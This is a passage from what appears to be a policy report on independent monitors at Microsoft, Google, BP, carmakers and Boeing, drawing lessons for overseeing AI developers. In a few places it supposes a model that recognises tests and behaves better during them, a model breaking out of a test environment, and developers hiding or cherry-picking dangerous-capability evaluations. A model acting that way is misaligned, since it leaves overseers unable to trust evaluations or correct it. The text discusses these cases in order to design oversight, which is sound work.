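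A more serious question is whether documentation was the right thing to work on for so long. The licences were meant to let other companies compete, but by May 2006 only 31 companies were using the programme, and 12 of them were selling products on which they owed royalties. Better documents might have attracted more companies, or few may have wanted to build such products at all, and counting defects could not show which. The committee could tell when a document matched the behaviour of Windows, but it had no comparable way to measure whether competition had recovered. Arnao and colleagues recommend that the Google committee track market outcomes as well as technical compliance.

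The committee's members didn't choose the target. The parties had negotiated the licensing duty before any of the engineers arrived, and the committee's job was to check that Microsoft fulfilled it. Similarly, if an AI agreement required a developer to document its evaluations completely, a skilled monitor could spend years improving the documents without finding out whether the models were safe.

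When Microsoft's engineers and the committee disagreed about a document, they could run Windows and see who was right. An AI monitor would often be unable to settle a dispute this way. It can rerun an evaluation to confirm the score, but if the dispute is about whether the evaluation would have revealed a dangerous ability, there may be nothing to check against until someone misuses the model.

### The committee for Google search

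In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. He refused the plaintiffs' request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Instead, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, orders Google to share parts of its search index and user data with approved rivals and supply them with search results and advertisements.

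A committee of five will help the plaintiffs enforce this. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and a majority of those three choose the other two. The Justice Department's choice chairs the committee. Members must be experts in "some combination of" software engineering, information retrieval, artificial intelligence, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security. This list is broader than the one for Microsoft's committee because the work covers more areas. The committee will advise on how to strip personal information from the shared data, how often Google should share it, and which rivals are fit to receive it.

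*Legal Update AI and the Google Search Remedies Trial*, from the industry group TechNet, summarises Google's objection to an earlier version of the plan. Google argued that the plaintiffs' side would pick four of the five members, who would have sweeping access to its code and user data without needing any expertise in search or privacy. The final list addresses the point about expertise because it includes information retrieval, the academic name for search. Google still chooses only one member directly.

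Google's committee has much the same access as Microsoft's had, with algorithms now listed alongside source code. Google doesn't have to provide a permanent office, but Arnao and colleagues urge the committee to establish a presence on site. The committee reports quarterly for its first three years and half-yearly after that. As at Microsoft, members must notify the plaintiffs immediately if they suspect a violation, but they must also report suspected attempts to get around the judgment's purpose. The addition matters because of Google's record in Europe, where regulators required it to offer Android users a choice of search engines and it auctioned the places on the list. The bidding favoured companies that made the most money per installation, so little-known search engines filled many of the slots. Google had met the literal requirement, but users gained little, and it took people who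 understood auctions to explain why.

The biggest legal change is that the court may now receive the committee's reports and recommendations when a plaintiff tries to enforce the judgment, though members still do not have to testify. The government's lawyers can therefore use the experts' findings directly. This gives Google's staff more reason to be guarded in interviews and the company more reason to contest each recommendation, which the judgment allows it to do in court.

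The conflict rules for Google's committee are looser than Microsoft's in one way and stricter in another. Members and staff need only have been away from Google and its competitors for six months before joining, and must stay away for a year after leaving. But the definition of a competitor includes any company that provides a general AI chatbot in the United States, so an engineer who joined the committee's staff would need the court's permission to work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google within a year of leaving. The Justice Department's ban for monitors lasts two years but covers only the company they monitored, so an AI researcher might find it easier to accept.

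| | Microsoft committee | Google search committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Three | Five |
| Chosen by the company | One | One |
| Required expertise | Software design and programming | A combination from a list that includes software engineering, AI, economics and privacy |
| Permanent office at the company | Yes | Not required |
| Regular reports | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six |
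| Findings usable in enforcement | No | Yes |
| Original term | Five years | Six years |

### Members, early disputes and appeals

Mehta approved the first three members in January 2026, about seven weeks after the judgment, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive, the Colorado group chose Gerry Campbell, a former AOL executive, and Google chose John Abowd, a Cornell economist. Those three members selected Dirk Bergemann, who teaches economics and computer science at Yale, and CJ Saretto, chief technology officer of the legal services company Axiom. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reports that the Justice Department cited Saretto's knowledge of AI and information retrieval.

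Arnao and colleagues advised the committee to get hands-on engineers, "not merely engineering management or product expertise". By that standard the five members seem a little short on engineering experience, since three have spent much of their careers as executives or managers and two are academics known mainly for economics. They will depend on their staff, whom the judgment lets them hire at Google's expense with the plaintiffs' approval. The staff need only meet the conflict rules, so lawyers and business analysts can join too. The blueprint recommends a predictable annual budget because investigations are hard to foresee and separate approvals would slow them down. The Justice Department's 2025 memorandum on monitors calls for nearly the opposite, an approved estimate before each phase of work.

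The first public dispute was over whether Google could see what its rivals submitted to the committee. Rivals that want Google's data must show the committee their business plans. Google argued that it could not challenge decisions about the core of its business without seeing these submissions. The Justice Department proposed that Google should normally see confidential material only if it appears in the committee's final written recommendations. A DuckDuckGo executive told the court that giving Google a "seat at the table" would expose competitors' plans to it. Mehta had not ruled when Courthouse News reported the dispute.

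Mehta refused to pause the remedies while Google appealed, partly because they were still months from taking effect. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival starts receiving data or search results, so that Google can ask again for a pause. Even after the plaintiffs and the committee agree on privacy safeguards, Google has up to six months to build them. Mehta has called the committee an "instrument" for helping the Justice Department enforce the remedies, and has said he is wary of settling small disputes, as Courthouse News reported earlier in the case. He has promised to hear significant objections, and Google will presumably raise many.

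Google appealed in January 2026 and the plaintiffs in February, and the appeals court in Washington has combined the cases, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Google, DOJ appeal remedies decision as US judge hires technical committee* (2026). Courthouse News expected argument later in the year, and no decision seems to have followed. The plaintiffs object that Mehta rejected a structural remedy, such as a sale of Chrome. D'Agostino (2026) argues more broadly in *Antitrust and Tech Giants* that courts should break up the largest technology firms more often because remedies like Google's are too mild. On that view, a technical committee is a costly way to supervise a company that still has an incentive to resist.

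### The referees in Epic v. Google

A second Google case produced a smaller committee with a different job. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, persuaded a jury in 2023 that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps. In October 2024, Judge James Donato in San Francisco ordered Google to open its Play Store to rival app stores. His injunction also called for a technical committee of three. Epic and Google would each choose one member, and those two members would choose the third.

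The committee settles disputes over the technology that the injunction requires, such as how a rival store gains access to the Play Store's catalogue of apps. If it can't settle a dispute, the parties can go to the judge. Its members are closer to referees than monitors, since they wait for Epic or Google to raise a problem. An appeals court upheld the remedies on 31 July 2025, as the California Lawyers Association notes. That November, Epic and Google jointly asked Donato to replace much of the injunction with terms they had agreed on, which would leave the committee with fewer disputes to settle.

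This arrangement depends on a well-informed opponent who is keen to complain. Epic's engineers will notice if Google makes it awkward to install a rival store, and Epic loses money until someone fixes it. Microsoft's licensees had a similar, if weaker, reason to report faulty documents. At an AI developer, the people at risk from a badly tested model are mostly members of the public who will never see the test results, and the rivals who could understand the results may be taking the same shortcuts. A committee there would have to rely on its own tests even more than Microsoft's did.

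## BP after Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

The outsiders who oversaw BP, the British oil company, were trying to prevent another explosion, whereas the technical committees at Microsoft and Google looked for unfair treatment of competitors. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. In April 2010 a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. After the first accident, BP set up an independent panel and then took on an outside expert for five years. After the second, prosecutors required two monitors, one for engineering and one for ethics.

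### Process safety

Process safety means preventing rare, catastrophic releases of dangerous materials or energy, like the one at Texas City. It covers equipment design, how often staff inspect the equipment, whether the alarms work, and how a plant checks a change before making it. Personal safety deals with slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. A company can do well at one and badly at the other, since a handrail that prevents a fall does not stop corrosion inside a pipe.

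Injuries are also much easier to learn from, because a large plant has enough of them each year for a falling rate to show real improvement. Explosions are too rare for that. Suppose one refinery has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 10% chance. The first has a 90% chance of going five years without one, and the second still has a 59% chance. After five years without an explosion, the managers of either could easily believe that their plant was safe.

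Engineers therefore distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which track the condition of the safeguards. The number of overdue inspections is a leading indicator. If a plant's usual 20 climbs to 100, a manager can see the trend within weeks, perhaps years before an explosion.

An AI developer could easily confuse the two kinds of safety. If its chatbot gives fewer harmful answers each month, users are better off, but that is very little evidence about whether the next model could break out of a test environment.

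### The Baker Panel

Besides the explosion, Texas City had two fatal incidents in 2004, a major hydrogen fire on 28 July 2005 and another serious incident on 10 August. A week later the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, an independent federal agency, urged BP to commission an outside review of its safety culture and oversight, and BP agreed the same day.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, James Baker, a lawyer and former secretary of state. Three of its eleven members, including Baker, came from politics, and the other eight had worked in engineering, science or industrial safety. Frank Bowman had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had pioneered the study of safety in software-driven systems. Douglas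 Wiegmann was a psychologist who had worked on aviation accidents, and Glenn Erwin monitored refinery safety for the steelworkers' union. The other four had spent decades in the chemical and oil industries.

Despite its members' experience, the panel relied on technical consultants to review process safety at BP's five US refineries. Members and staff visited the plants, interviewed people from refinery workers up to corporate managers, surveyed the workforce and held public meetings in nearby towns. They also met with other companies to learn how those companies managed the same risks. BP paid for the work and could comment on factual accuracy, but the panel had the final say over the report. The review took almost 15 months.

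The Baker panel differed from a monitor in that its charter told members not to assign blame for the Texas City explosion, and they set out to measure BP against good industry practice rather than the law. They could therefore criticise BP for something legal.

The panel's main finding was that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control. BP had internal standards for process safety, but its refineries fell behind on them in areas such as equipment inspections, critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices. No senior executive had the specific job of leading process safety in refining. Refinery managers changed too often, and corporate management overloaded staff with initiatives. At three of the five refineries, including Texas City, BP had not built enough trust for workers and managers to speak openly. The panel didn't find enough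 information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

Engineers had to be on site to see how far BP's equipment had fallen behind its written standards. A lawyer who read only the standards would probably have found little to criticise.

### What yearly reporting saw and missed

The panel made ten recommendations, including an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for five years, according to CBS News. It also recommended that the board report publicly on progress, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*. The Chemical Safety Board finished its own investigation in 2007 and called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and to adopt new indicators of safety performance.

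BP gave the five-year job to L. Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, who reported once a year. Wilson was a chemical engineer and a retired vice president of the oil company ConocoPhillips. Although the panel called the position a monitor, he answered to BP's board, whereas a monitor usually answers to a public authority. He understood refineries and had helped write the recommendations, so he knew them well but was less likely than a newcomer to notice anything they had left out.

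BP's separate 2005 settlement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, required an outside audit of the Texas City plant and the correction of its deficiencies. The consultancy AcuTech won approval to do the audit. Lawyers for the victims later submitted an expert's report alleging that BP had violated the settlement. Prosecutors replied that some of the allegations were factually wrong and that the expert seemed to misunderstand the regulations, according to Southeast Texas Record's *Prosecutors say BP is living up to safety standards*.

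In March 2009 a federal court accepted BP's guilty plea over the explosion and put the subsidiary that ran the refinery on probation for three years. Compliance with the OSHA settlement was a condition of the probation. Later that year OSHA cited BP for hazards it had left uncorrected at Texas City. The two sides still disagreed about how much work the settlement required. In an August 2010 agreement with OSHA, BP promised to do the remaining work that "OSHA maintains" the 2005 settlement called for. An exhibit to the agreement lists the repairs that BP maintained it had already finished.

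The citations do not prove that Wilson's reports were wrong. He was tracking BP's progress on recommendations about leadership, culture and management across five refineries, while OSHA was checking whether BP had made particular repairs at one of them. BP could make real progress on the recommendations while some hazards at Texas City remained. More frequent reports of the same kind would not have helped, because any hazard that had remained since 2005 was present during every review, and only someone who checked the equipment would have found it.

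Timing mattered in the summer of 2005, when the hydrogen fire and the next serious incident came 13 days apart. The Chemical Safety Board could respond within a week because its investigators were already working on the March explosion. An expert who visited once a year would probably have learned of both incidents after the fact.

Wilson's remit was also limited to the refineries. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, he was still serving his five-year term, and two BP subsidiaries were on probation, one for Texas City and one for oil spills in Alaska in 2006. None of this oversight dealt with drilling in the Gulf. Justice Department policy favours narrow remits, which could leave the same gap at an AI developer.

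### Two monitors for two kinds of crime

In January 2013 a court accepted a guilty plea from the BP subsidiary that drilled the Gulf well on 14 charges, including 11 of manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress. BP admitted that its two supervisors on the rig had seen clear signs of oil and gas entering the well and had not taken obvious steps to prevent a blowout. It also admitted that a senior executive had misled Congress about the spill. He withheld data that contradicted BP's public estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, while its own engineers were producing much higher figures. Scientists later put the flow at more than 60,000 barrels a day, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. BP Exploration and Production, Inc*.

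The November 2012 plea agreement divided oversight of BP along the same lines as its crimes. A process safety monitor would review how BP managed the risks of deepwater drilling in the Gulf. An ethics monitor would review its code of conduct, with particular attention to its dealings with regulators. BP paid for both, and the Justice Department had to approve each choice. BP said both would serve for four years, during a five-year probation. A separate independent auditor would report every year on whether BP was complying with the conditions of its probation, according to MarineLink's *Deepwater Horizon*. *The State Of Environmental Crime Enforcement*, a legal survey of 2012, called the terms "unprecedented in scope".

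The auditor's job was the easiest to define because the plea agreement contained specific engineering rules, which the Department of Justice (2013) described in a court filing supporting the plea. BP needed a minimum number of shear rams on every blowout preventer it used in deepwater drilling. A blowout preventer is the stack of valves that seals a well in an emergency, and shear rams are blades that cut through the drill pipe. Outside specialists had to verify the preventers' maintenance, and experts had to approve certain cement designs. BP also had to run a centre that monitored its drilling in real time, give regulators reasonable access to it, and keep a safety organisation with the authority to stop any operation.

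*More on BP's guilty plea* (2012), a commentary on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, described many of these conditions as "just common sense" and gave the number of shear rams as two. An auditor with no engineering training can confirm that a blowout preventer has two shear rams, but judging whether two are enough requires an understanding of deepwater wells. That kind of judgment fell to the process safety monitor.

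The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also suspended BP from winning federal contracts. The two sides settled that dispute with EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014), which ran for five years and added another independent auditor. It extended the ethics monitor's work from BP's Gulf drilling to its US businesses generally, but left the process safety monitor's duties unchanged. It also included plans for three complete ethics reviews over the five years, or one every 20 months on average.

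### Who they were and what the public saw

The two monitors needed very different expertise. One had to judge whether BP had properly analysed the hazards of drilling a deepwater well, and the other whether managers listened to staff who raised concerns and whether the head of ethics had enough authority. In its annual report to EPA for 2015, BP (2016) refers to both men only by title, so a reader can't tell from it whether the process safety monitor was an engineer. By contrast, the Baker Panel had printed a biography of every member. An internal BP update from 2019 names EPA's auditor as the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

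The public also saw less of the monitors' findings than of the panel's. BP put the Baker Panel's full report, more than 370 pages, on its website. After Deepwater Horizon, BP had to create a public website with compliance information, as the Environmental Law Institute notes, and it published a progress report each year. The later civil settlement over the spill, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* (2016), listed documents that BP had to post publicly. The monitors' reports went to BP and the Justice Department, and BP forwarded them to EPA and its auditor, so outsiders seem to have had to rely on BP's summaries.

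### A first report and its 113 recommendations

The first round of reports from BP's four overseers reached the company in 2015:

| Overseer | Subject | Period reviewed | Date of report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics monitor | Code of conduct and dealings with regulators | First review, which ended 31 October 2014 | 30 March 2015; final version 26 August |
| Process safety monitor | Deepwater drilling in the Gulf | First review | 22 July 2015 |
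| EPA's independent auditor | Compliance with the EPA agreement | 2014 | 10 August 2015 |
| Probation auditor | Compliance with the plea agreement | 2014 | 14 August 2015 |

The process safety monitor's first report came almost two and a half years after the court accepted the plea. The ethics monitor took five months to write up his review and another five to finalise the report. When the auditors reported on 2014, some of the events they covered were well over a year old.

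The process safety monitor made 113 recommendations. Thirty days later BP objected that they might exceed his remit, conflict with regulations or be otherwise inadvisable. By the end of October 2015 the two sides had agreed on 83 alternative recommendations and had merged or dropped ten others, which left 20 in dispute. The Justice Department met with the monitor, BP and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the federal regulator of offshore drilling, and gave its decision on 16 December. BP adopted ten of the disputed recommendations in alternative form, two had to wait for new regulations, and the other eight were dropped or merged into the ten. BP submitted its last action plan on 29 January 2016, six months after the report and exactly three years after the court had accepted the plea.

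BP mentions no comparable dispute with the ethics monitor. It agreed an action plan with him and started work. Companies presumably find it easier to accept advice about training and hotlines than about how to drill a well. BP's engineers may have improved the process safety monitor's proposals, since they knew the wells better than he did, or BP may have negotiated weaker ones. BP's report does not give the wording of the original proposals or the alternatives.

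Engineers at an AI developer would surely contest technical recommendations too. In BP's case, the Justice Department could ask a regulator that knew drilling. AI training has no such regulator, so prosecutors would need their own advisers to settle a dispute between the monitor and the company.

### Whether separate monitors worked

Having two monitors protected the engineering work from neglect. If prosecutors had appointed one person to examine both the rig and the false statements to Congress, they might well have picked a former prosecutor and made drilling one item in a long work plan. At several carmakers, they later appointed one lawyer instead, with engineers working under that lawyer.

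The EPA auditor's first report suggests what oversight without much engineering can produce. The auditor made 165 checks and found seven deficiencies, all administrative. For example, BP had sent one internal audit report late, had told staff in Puerto Rico about the agreement late and only orally, and had hired four senior people without first checking them against a federal database of excluded contractors. Three of the seven concerned how the head of ethics reported to BP's boards and executives. None involved a well, although the agreement had a section on process safety.

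But dividing the work can leave a gap between the two monitors. BP's deception about the oil flow was partly an engineering matter, because only someone who understood the estimates could have known that the public figure was far too low. An AI developer that toned down an alarming evaluation before showing it to a regulator would likewise combine deception with a technical question. The EPA agreement required the auditor to send its reports to both monitors, but BP's list of recipients for each monitor's first report doesn't include the other monitor. They may have shared findings informally. An order for an AI developer could require the monitors to share drafts and review some cases together.

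The accident record cannot show whether BP's drilling became safer. BP had no second disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon during its probation, but a company with a 10% risk of such a disaster each year would more likely than not go five years without one. BP reported that in 2015 neither monitor found a violation of its probation, and that the probation auditor found no failure to comply. The EPA agreement states that it is not an endorsement of BP's ethics or process safety programmes.

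According to the internal update, BP had completed all of its more than 3,250 milestones shortly before that agreement expired in March 2019. This shows that BP did what it had agreed to do, but not that its wells were safer. Another internal BP document, from around August 2019, lists an ethics and compliance audit as postponed because of a reorganisation. One delayed audit proves little, but it suggests that such work can slip quickly once the outsiders have left.

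### Leading indicators between reviews

When reports arrive years apart, a monitor knows little about what happens between them. Leading indicators can provide some of that information. In 2014 BP agreed with the offshore regulator on leading and lagging indicators for its Gulf operations, and the board of the drilling subsidiary received the results at its meetings in 2015. A committee that oversaw safety in BP's drilling division met ten times that year, while the process safety monitor issued one report. A monitor who received the indicators every month could ask about a worsening trend long before the next report was due.

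At an AI developer, useful figures might include the number of overdue tests for dangerous abilities, uninvestigated alerts from test environments, and exceptions managers have granted to security rules. A monitor could check these every week with little effort and visit when one rose sharply.

Staff can make such figures look better without fixing anything, for example by moving the due dates of overdue inspections, so a monitor would have to check a sample of the records, as the technical committee did at Microsoft. The figures also cover only the hazards someone has thought to list, and the Baker Panel found that BP's system did not reliably identify hazards. This problem would be worse with AI, because a new model may have abilities that no existing test covers.

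BP's experience also offers little evidence that the indicators changed anyone's decisions. Its 2015 report includes the figures given to the drilling subsidiary's board but not what the board did about them. The boards of BP and four of its subsidiaries also reviewed the full report to EPA for 2014, and none gave management any directions in response.

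## Lawyers leading engineers at Toyota, General Motors, Takata and Volkswagen

After Deepwater Horizon, prosecutors appointed one monitor for BP's drilling and another for its ethics. In each of four motor-industry cases between 2014 and 2017, the authorities instead appointed a single lawyer, who could hire technical staff. All four lawyers had held senior posts at the Justice Department.

| Company | Problem with the product | Monitor | Former post | Period |
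| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toyota | Accelerator pedals that jammed | David Kelley | US attorney in Manhattan | August 2014 to August 2017 |
| General Motors (GM) | Ignition switches that slipped and disabled the airbags | Bart Schwartz | Head of the criminal division in the same office | Three years from late 2015 |
| Takata | Airbag inflators that could explode | John Buretta | Senior official in the Criminal Division | December 2015 to at least December 2020 |
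| Volkswagen | Software that cheated on emissions tests | Larry Thompson | Deputy attorney general | June 2017 to September 2020 |

### Faults and false statements

In August 2009 a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a Lexus in San Diego, and the crash killed a family of four. Toyota recalled eight models and told customers that it had "addressed the root cause" of unintended acceleration. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*, Toyota's engineers knew it had not. One had listed the Corolla, which Toyota had not recalled, among the three worst vehicles for trapped pedals, and others had circulated a chart that gave it the lowest rating. Toyota was also hiding a second fault, a plastic part that could make some pedals stick.

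Toyota paid $1.2 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. According to Toyota (2014), Kelley's job was to review how the company made safety statements, shared accident information internally and prepared certain technical reports. Reviewing the technical reports took him into engineering, but the rest of the job was mainly about communication.

Buretta's authority over Takata came from a 2015 consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, rather than from a criminal case. He oversaw Takata's compliance with the order and helped the agency oversee the carmakers' repairs, according to Automotive Fleet's *Monitor Appointed for Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2015). In his first public report, in November 2017, he found that 20 million of 31.5 million affected vehicles (64%) still had defective inflators, according to Claims Journal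 (2017).

A monitor can track repairs like these without knowing why an inflator explodes, but the number of repairs doesn't show whether Takata had learned to build safer inflators. A separate panel that Takata set up to examine its manufacturing criticised its product design and its reliance on customers and regulators to check quality, according to Gardner Web's *Panel Blames Takata's Corporate Culture for Airbag Crisis*.

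Thompson was both the monitor under Volkswagen's criminal plea agreement and the auditor under its civil settlements with the Environmental Protection Agency and California, according to Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*. He therefore oversaw the company's honesty as well as its compliance with environmental terms.

### How the GM question became an engineering one

GM's case is the best documented, because prosecutors filed the whole agreement in court with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM fitted some cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. If the key slipped out of the "Run" position, the driver lost power steering, power brakes and the front airbags. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths when it settled in 2015, while Gardner Web's *Ex-U.S. Prosecutor to Monitor GM's Recall Process* linked the switches to 124 deaths.

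GM knew by 2005 that the ignition switch moved too easily, but in June of that year it told consumers there was no safety problem. In April 2006 a GM engineer ordered a better switch for new cars and kept the old part number. GM did nothing then about the cars already on the road and did not recall them until February 2014.

A carmaker must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five business days of identifying it, so prosecutors had to establish when GM had identified this one. The dates on its memos were not enough, because a reader who doesn't know that the airbags depend on the key's position would take a complaint about a car stalling for a nuisance, not a fault that could kill. Prosecutors concluded that GM's staff had plainly made that connection by the spring of 2012, nearly two years before the recall.

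Much of the evidence came from GM's own internal investigation, which prosecutors credited with a steady supply of "unvarnished facts". Because that investigation had already established what went wrong with the switch, Schwartz's task was to find out whether GM would recognise and report the next such fault.

The agreement had Schwartz review whether GM corrected safety statements that turned out to be wrong, whether it followed its own recall process, how it dealt with known defects in the used cars it certified for sale, and whether engineering analyses from lawsuits reached the staff who decided on recalls. The last subject needed engineers most. If a dead driver's family sued and its expert found a weak switch, a lawyer on Schwartz's team could trace whether GM's legal department had passed the analysis on, and how quickly. But the team would need engineers to choose which lawsuits to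 trace and to notice an analysis that GM's lawyers had wrongly dismissed as unimportant.

A lawyer comparing the parts lists for a 2005 car and a 2008 one would have seen the same part number for both switches and reasonably concluded that the switch had not changed. An engineer could have measured the force needed to turn each switch and found the difference.

Schwartz could attend any meeting in the United States on a subject within his remit, and employees could contact him anonymously. GM had to adopt every recommendation he made unless it objected and prosecutors agreed to excuse it. However, GM could withhold privileged documents as long as it used its best efforts to convey the information in some other way. Companies are especially likely to claim privilege over engineering work done for a lawsuit, so his team may have struggled to see some of the files that mattered most. An AI developer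 could create the same obstacle by having its lawyers commission the technical investigation of an escaped model.

Under the agreement, Schwartz could not review whether GM's decisions about compliance with NHTSA's rules were correct. With narrow exceptions, he also had no oversight of product development, vehicle engineering or investment. He could report that an analysis had never reached the recall staff, but not that the staff were wrong to leave the cars on the road.

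If prosecutors copied these limits into an AI developer's agreement, the monitor could not review most training and release decisions, because they are forms of product development. The limits were easier to defend at GM because NHTSA could investigate a defect and press for a recall itself, whereas AI has no equivalent federal regulator.

### Who supplied the engineering knowledge

The agreement let Schwartz hire consultants and other experts at GM's expense, at their usual hourly rates and with no stated cap. None of the four monitorships seems to have a published total cost. Schwartz also ran Guidepost Solutions, a monitoring and investigations firm. Its *General Motors* describes the monitorship as a review of recall processes and information-sharing. Public accounts don't seem to name any engineers on his team.

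The agreement limited his choice of engineers by excluding anyone who had ever worked for GM or been directly adverse to it in a legal proceeding. This ruled out former GM engineers, who knew its parts and test methods. The second exclusion might also have ruled out engineers who had testified against GM, though prosecutors could have read it as covering only the opposing parties.

GM hired Jeffrey Taylor, a former US attorney, to deal with the monitor, so former prosecutors led on both sides. Taylor later wrote a chapter in the guide by Barkow and colleagues that advises companies to include their own specialists on the team that works with the monitor, who can explain the business and find the right witnesses. For a carmaker, he recommends factory visits, because outsiders rarely appreciate how hard it is to build a car.

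Taylor also suggests that companies arrange the monitor's interviews, debrief employees afterwards and check draft reports for factual mistakes. This is general advice, and GM may not have followed all of it. Much of it is sensible, since a monitor who misunderstands an engineer will make bad recommendations. But a lawyer without independent engineers would rely on the company both for the facts and for the training needed to question them. At an AI developer, the researchers explaining an evaluation to the monitor might be the ones who designed it.

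More is known about Volkswagen's team. Thompson had about 20 people in 2017 and said he might triple the team to 60, according to Gardner Web's *U.S. Overseer May Triple Staff to Monitor VW Compliance*. McDevitt reported in Compliance Week that both deputy monitors were lawyers. Scott Marrah, a former prosecutor, handled fraud and ethics, and Benjamin Wilson, the chairman of an environmental law firm, handled emissions. Atherton wrote in Legal News that the team included automotive engineers, fraud investigators, compliance specialists and former prosecutors. The number of engineers does not seem to be public.

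This arrangement gave emissions a senior place on the team but put an environmental lawyer in charge of the subject. Engineers who thought a test was inadequate presumably had to persuade Wilson and then Thompson before the point could appear in a report. Microsoft's technical committee had no lawyer above it deciding which findings to pass on.

### Testing and reporting

In November 2018, about 17 months into the job and nearly halfway through his original term, Thompson said that his team had reviewed thousands of pages and spoken with hundreds of employees, according to Shalal of Reuters. He and Volkswagen would now begin testing whether its new compliance procedures worked. Such tests check, for example, whether staff would catch an attempt to cheat, which is different from measuring a car's exhaust.

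A dispute over access may have caused part of the delay. DW's *VW auditor* (2018) reports that Thompson objected to the company withholding information on grounds of privacy and legal privilege. In October 2019 the Justice Department and Thompson gave Volkswagen another 90 days to test and adjust its measures before he had to certify its compliance programme. He finished in September 2020. According to Volkswagen, his last audit report, issued that June, found no new violations of the relevant settlements. Porsche, a Volkswagen group brand, was outside the monitorship throughout, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and Team Complete Monitorship*.

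Thompson published audit reports on Volkswagen in August 2018, September 2019 and June 2020. Buretta's first public report on Takata came almost two years after his appointment, and three updates followed at intervals of 11 to 13 months. Schwartz had to report to prosecutors at least every four months, or about nine times in three years. He could report sooner, and had to notify them promptly if GM appeared to have broken the law or the agreement. Prosecutors can therefore require reports more than once a year, even from a lawyer monitoring one of the world's largest manufacturers.

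Schwartz reported more often, but his reports went to GM and the prosecutors, who could share them with other agencies, while Buretta and Thompson issued public ones. That makes it hard to judge whether reporting every four months helped Schwartz catch problems earlier.

A carmaker also changes its products much more slowly than an AI developer does. According to the Justice Department, Toyota fully redesigned each model only about once every three to five years, so Kelley's term might have covered one redesign of each model.

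### Whether lawyers can find this kind of deceit

The argument for a lawyer is strongest at Toyota, where engineers had written down what they knew. Besides the Corolla chart, an employee had listed 39 warranty cases that might involve sticking pedals and given the problem the highest priority. A lawyer could have compared these documents with the company's public assurances and seen the contradiction without understanding how the pedals worked.

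A former prosecutor is also well placed to find out what people have avoided writing down. In October 2009 Toyota cancelled a safer pedal design for US cars because it feared that NHTSA would discover the fault. Managers gave the order orally and told staff not to put it in writing. A good interviewer might have got someone to talk about it. An engineer could have discovered the cancellation by checking whether the pedals in new cars still used the old plastic.

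Volkswagen's cheating would have been much harder to find by reading documents. The cars passed the laboratory test, so the official results would have looked fine to a lawyer checking them against the rules. Unless an employee confessed or had described the software's purpose in writing, someone would have had to examine the code or measure the exhaust under different conditions. A monitor of an AI developer could face a similar problem even if the company were honest. If a model learned to recognise tests and behaved better during them, the company could report good results without knowing they were misleading.

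The four cases are also a skewed sample. Prosecutors can bring a fraud case only when they can prove that someone knew the truth, which often means finding evidence in emails and memos. A company that fooled everyone with badly chosen data is less likely to get a monitor, so these cases probably make lawyers look better suited to the work than they are.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor who contributed to the guide by Barkow and colleagues, argues that monitors should be compliance experts in the relevant industry, and doubts that former prosecutors should be appointed so often. He adds that prosecutors lack the experience to evaluate monitors' reports. If so, a lawyer's report on a technical subject may go to other lawyers who are no better able to spot its mistakes.

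An AI developer could mislead regulators using only accurate figures. It might run ten evaluations of a model's hacking ability and publish the three with the lowest scores. A lawyer could discover this by asking for the results of every evaluation. But if the developer ran only three, chosen because it expected the model to fail them, its records would match the published figures. The monitor would need an engineer to recognise that the tests were poorly chosen and to run better ones. A lawyer could still lead the monitorship, provided the agreement let the senior engineer order those tests and send the results to prosecutors even if the lawyer disagreed.

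## Boeing and the 737 MAX

GM's monitor could not judge whether engineers had made the right decision. In 2024 prosecutors proposed a monitor with the same limit for Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. A judge rejected the deal, and Boeing instead got a consultant it could nominate itself. Throughout, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, could ground Boeing's planes and limit how many it built.

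### What Boeing hid from the regulator

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they made its nose pitch up in a sharp, fast turn. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. In 2015 Boeing employees told the FAA group that sets pilot training that MCAS could activate only in such turns, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. That was true at the time, but Boeing then lowered the minimum speed to about 20%, so the software could also activate around takeoff and landing.

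Boeing disclosed the change to the FAA staff who judged whether the plane was airworthy, but not to the group that set training requirements. It admitted this in a statement of facts attached to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing's motive was financial, because the plane would have been less attractive to airlines if the FAA had required training in a full flight simulator. Prosecutors put Boeing's gain from avoiding that requirement at $243.6 million.

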